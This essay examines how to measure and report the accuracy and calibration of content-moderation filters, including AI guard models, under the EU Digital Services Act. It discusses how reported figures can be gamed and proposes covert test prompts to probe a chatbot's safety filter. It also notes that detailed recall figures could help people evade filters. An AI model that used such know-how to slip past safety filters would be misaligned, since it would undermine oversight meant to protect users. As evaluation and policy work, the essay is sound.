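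The easiest way for a company to inflate recall is to count only the violations it has already found, as TikTok seems to have done. A rule can prevent this by defining the denominator as all violations among posts that were publicly visible or removed during the period, including violations nobody reported.

### The legal case for both measures

Wei and colleagues argue that EU law supports reading "accuracy" in the DSA as precision and recall. They point to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, which also required "accuracy". According to the expert guidelines behind that proposal, accuracy might not be the best measure for every application, and alternatives include false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. On this reading, the DSA's term can mean whichever measures suit content moderation.

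They then connect the measures to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Low precision means a platform removes permitted speech, which affects freedom of expression. Low recall leaves hateful content online, which affects the right to non-discrimination. Measuring both costs money, which affects the freedom to conduct a business, so they work hard to make recall cheaper to estimate. They advise regulators to consider the two measures separately, because a combined F1 score would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

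The link between recall and non-discrimination is convincing for hate speech but not for spam or fraud, where some other interest would have to justify the burden. The European Commission has since put both measures in its template, so the argument now matters mainly for how companies calculate them. If a company measures recall only on a convenient test set, a regulator can't use the figure to weigh free expression against protection from hatred.

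### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It compares how confident a filter is in its decisions with how often they are correct. Confidence here means the probability that the filter assigns to its own decision, so a filter that gives a post a 0.1 chance of being a violation is 90% confident that the post is permitted. To calculate ECE, a tester sorts decisions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

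ECE = Σ (decisions in band / all decisions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Take 1,000 decisions in three bands:

| Decisions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 3.0 |
| 300 | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.0 |

The ECE is 7.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated filter would score zero.

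Most filters for AI models do worse than this example. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' answers, and they consider anything above 10% poor. The filters were mostly overconfident. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

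Newer filters are not reliably better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 filters on seven datasets and found average expected calibration errors (ECE, the gap between a filter's confidence and its accuracy) between 8.75% and 25.8%, with its own filter at the low end. Errors varied even more between datasets. Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's filters, had an ECE of 2.5% on one dataset and 26.6% on another. For a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian, the range was 3.3% to 65.4%. A developer that could choose the dataset could therefore report a much lower error than its filter has on other data.

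Overconfidence also affects general language models used as moderators. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* tested one on 142,658 comments. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of human annotators considered it toxic. Recalibrating the scores reduced the error on natural traffic from 33% to 13%.

Recalibration can take very little effort, which makes ECE easy to game. *Safety-Flag* divided each model's raw scores by a single number, a method called temperature scaling, and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decisions. A company could do the same and announce a large improvement while removing the same posts as before. The correction also may not carry over to new material. When Liu and colleagues tuned it on one dataset and applied it to the others, WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

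A useless filter can also have a low ECE. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a filter that gives every post a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated and detects nothing. The average can hide a large error on one type of item. In *Safety-Flag*, one model had a calibration error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

A calibration figure from a test set in which half the posts are harmful can also badly mislead anyone choosing a threshold for a live platform, even if the figure is correct for the test set. Suppose 80% of the posts scored 0.8 in such a set are violations. On a platform where one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, only about 0.4% of the posts with that score would be violations, if the filter scores violating and non-violating posts as it did in the test.

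A table of live traffic by score band would be much more useful than a single expected calibration error (ECE). For each band, the company would publish the number of posts, the number labelled and the share of labelled posts that broke the rules. Readers could then calculate precision and recall at any boundary between bands, and see whether precision rose because the classifier improved or because the company raised the threshold. The company could reuse many of the labels it collected to estimate recall, but it would also need labels for removed posts.

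### When calibration matters

Calibration matters when a company uses a fixed score threshold to decide what to do. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a rule that compares the cost of human review with the cost of an undetected mistake. If a review costs €0.50, a mistake costs €10 and reviewers are always right, the company should send a decision to a reviewer whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If a filter reports 97% confidence but is right only 85% of the time, many decisions that people should check would go unreviewed.

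A poorly calibrated filter's threshold can also stop working when the material changes. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small filter with and without a calibration step, chose a confidence threshold for each version on development data, and tested both on unfamiliar kinds of input. The threshold remained useful only for the calibrated version. A company that introduces its filter in a new country or product faces a similar problem.

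Calibration matters less if the company sends a fixed share of decisions to reviewers, such as the least confident half, because only the order of the scores then determines which cases are reviewed. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, setting aside the half of cases a filter was least confident about reduced the error rate from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. A regulator that wants to know whether reviewers see the cases the filter is most likely to get wrong should ask for both error rates.

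Calibration is largely irrelevant to hash matching, because the software measures how similar two fingerprints are, not the probability that a post breaks the rules. A regulator should ask instead how often matches are false and how many database entries are wrong.

A well-calibrated filter can still have a bad threshold. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated and the company removes everything that scores above 0.3. About 65% of the removals that score around 0.35 will be mistakes, as the scores predict. Readers can see this problem if the company reports precision separately for the lower score bands.

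### Why a target should come first

The DSA requires companies to disclose results but not to commit to any, which Agarwal and colleagues identify as its main gap. Unless a company declares a target, its published figures can't count as a failure.

Suppose a platform commits to 97% precision for hate speech removals in Polish. Reviewers later recheck 1,000 removals and uphold 95.5%, with a margin of error of 1.3 points. Even the top of that range, 96.8%, is below the target, so the platform has missed it. If reviewers had rechecked only 300 removals, the range would have reached about 97.8% and the result would have been inconclusive. This gives companies a reason to prefer small samples, so the rule should fix the sample size in advance.

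The platform should declare a recall target for the same removals. Otherwise, it could meet the precision target simply by raising the threshold.

Regulators could let each service choose its own numbers, as long as it published them where users could see them before the period began. A game for young children might reasonably accept more wrongful removals than a site for political debate.

### What a checkable account contains

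Agarwal and colleagues list eight things that a published account needs before outsiders can test it. In plain terms, they are:

1. the scope: the policy, market, language, part of the service, type of enforcement and dates, with reversals assigned to the period of the original decision
2. the number of decisions, and how many of them users could contest
3. the number of those decisions that the company reversed, and the number of misses it confirmed
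4. the target, the date when the company set it, whether it applies to this period or is a long-term aim, and a statement that the company set it independently of the reversals
5. the source of each accuracy figure: a sample, complaint records or mere assertion
6. the assumed share of reversals and confirmed misses that were not real errors, and how large it would have to be to overturn the finding
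7. a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when the records are too thin to test the target
8. the result: a missed target, no contradiction found, or not enough information.

They consider the first three items and the fifth more or less available under the EU template, so the target is the main addition. They also say that companies already calculate everything on the list. As Meta employees, they are well placed to know this about a large platform, but smaller ones may not do so.

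The list has one weakness. A company could satisfy the fifth item by admitting that its precision figure is an assertion, so the account could be complete without containing a measurement. Three more items would fix this:

9. the sample size, sampling method and 95% margin for both precision and recall
10. who judged the samples, and how often independent reviewers agreed with them
11. the table by score band, for any filter that uses scores to choose an action.

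### Objections to the list

Companies that face criticism for missing a target will be tempted to set low ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring them to publish the target they use internally and to explain any change. Outsiders can't see internal targets, but an auditor could compare the published target with the internal one in an afternoon, and DSA auditors already do this kind of check. Even a low target would be informative, because a platform that promised only 70% precision would be telling users it accepts that three in ten of its removals will be wrong.

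A company could also keep its target but change which posts count towards it, for example by moving difficult posts into another category. The target therefore has to specify its scope. If the company needs to change that scope, it should report one period under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of any improvement came from the change.

The burden is a more serious objection. Ten policy areas, 24 languages and three parts of a service make 720 combinations, and rechecking 1,000 removals in each would take 720,000 labels. Many combinations wouldn't contain 1,000 removals. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only for combinations with enough decisions to test them, and would have companies report the share of combinations that had a target. This is sensible, but it would leave small languages with the least protection. Regulators could reduce the gap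 by pooling decisions from several periods for those languages.

They also oppose a compulsory method, because a bad one would be worse than several good ones that companies disclose. But disclosure achieved little in the first EU reports, because companies measured different things. A rule could require a random sample of a minimum size and a stated margin of error, and still let companies choose how to stratify the sample or which software to use.

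Finally, detailed figures could help people evade a filter. An overall precision figure would hardly help them, but a recall of 20% for one kind of fraud in one language would show criminals that the filter misses most fraud of that kind. The table by score band could also reveal roughly where a threshold lies. Companies could give such details to the regulator and auditor immediately and publish them later or in broader groups. For filters against biological weapons, some of the figures should probably stay confidential, but companies should still disclose the rate at which these filters block harmless questions.

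### The list applied to a chatbot filter

Anthropic's cyber filter for Claude Fable 5.1 is a good test case because the company has published more about it than most developers do.

| Item | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | The filter and the types of request, but no results by language |
| **Number of decisions** | Apparently none |
| **Reversals and confirmed misses** | Apparently none |
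| **Target** | Apparently none |
| **Source of the figures** | Harmful examples and sampled user sessions |
| **Sample size and margin** | None with the filter results |
| **Who judged** | A language model, for wrongful blocks |
| **Table by score band** | Apparently none |

The account meets one item fully and two in part, so outsiders can't check it. The filter may still be very good.

The share of blocks that are wrongful would be the easiest figure to start with. Anthropic could draw 1,000 blocked conversations at random, have people sort them into its four categories of cyber request, and publish the share in each. The margin of error would be at most three percentage points. Readers could then decide whether to count blocks in the "safety margin" as mistakes.

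Privacy is the main difficulty, because some business customers' contracts forbid anyone to read their conversations. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to avoid this problem by having a second model predict whether a filter's decisions were right. They tested this on each of 13 public datasets, using examples only from the other 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard made the right decision 69% of the time on average. The most accurate predictor judged those decisions correctly 83% of the time but identified only 62% of the filter's mistakes. A predictor given only a scrambled fingerprint of the text identified 29%.

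Faulkner and colleagues conclude that such predictions are not reliable in every setting. They could help a developer find suspicious blocks, but they aren't good enough for a published error rate. Anthropic could instead ask a random sample of blocked users for permission to read the conversation. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so Anthropic should also publish the share who agreed.

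Random sampling won't work for measuring how often a filter misses harmful conversations, because misses may be too rare. If the filter let through one harmful conversation in every million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 100 million to find 100. An outside body could instead send hidden test prompts through ordinary accounts, with Anthropic's permission but without telling it which prompts or accounts to expect. If the filter blocked all 3,000 prompts in a test, its miss rate on prompts of that kind would almost certainly be below 0.1%. The testers would have to write new prompts for every round, and the result would not cover attacks that nobody had thought of.

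Anthropic could then declare two targets before a release, such as blocking at least 99% of the hidden prompts and interrupting no more than one in 1,000 harmless coding sessions. Score bands would matter for the probe, which selects the conversations for the second stage. Anthropic should also record the stage at which each missed prompt got through, because a better second-stage classifier would not have caught a prompt that the probe never passed on.
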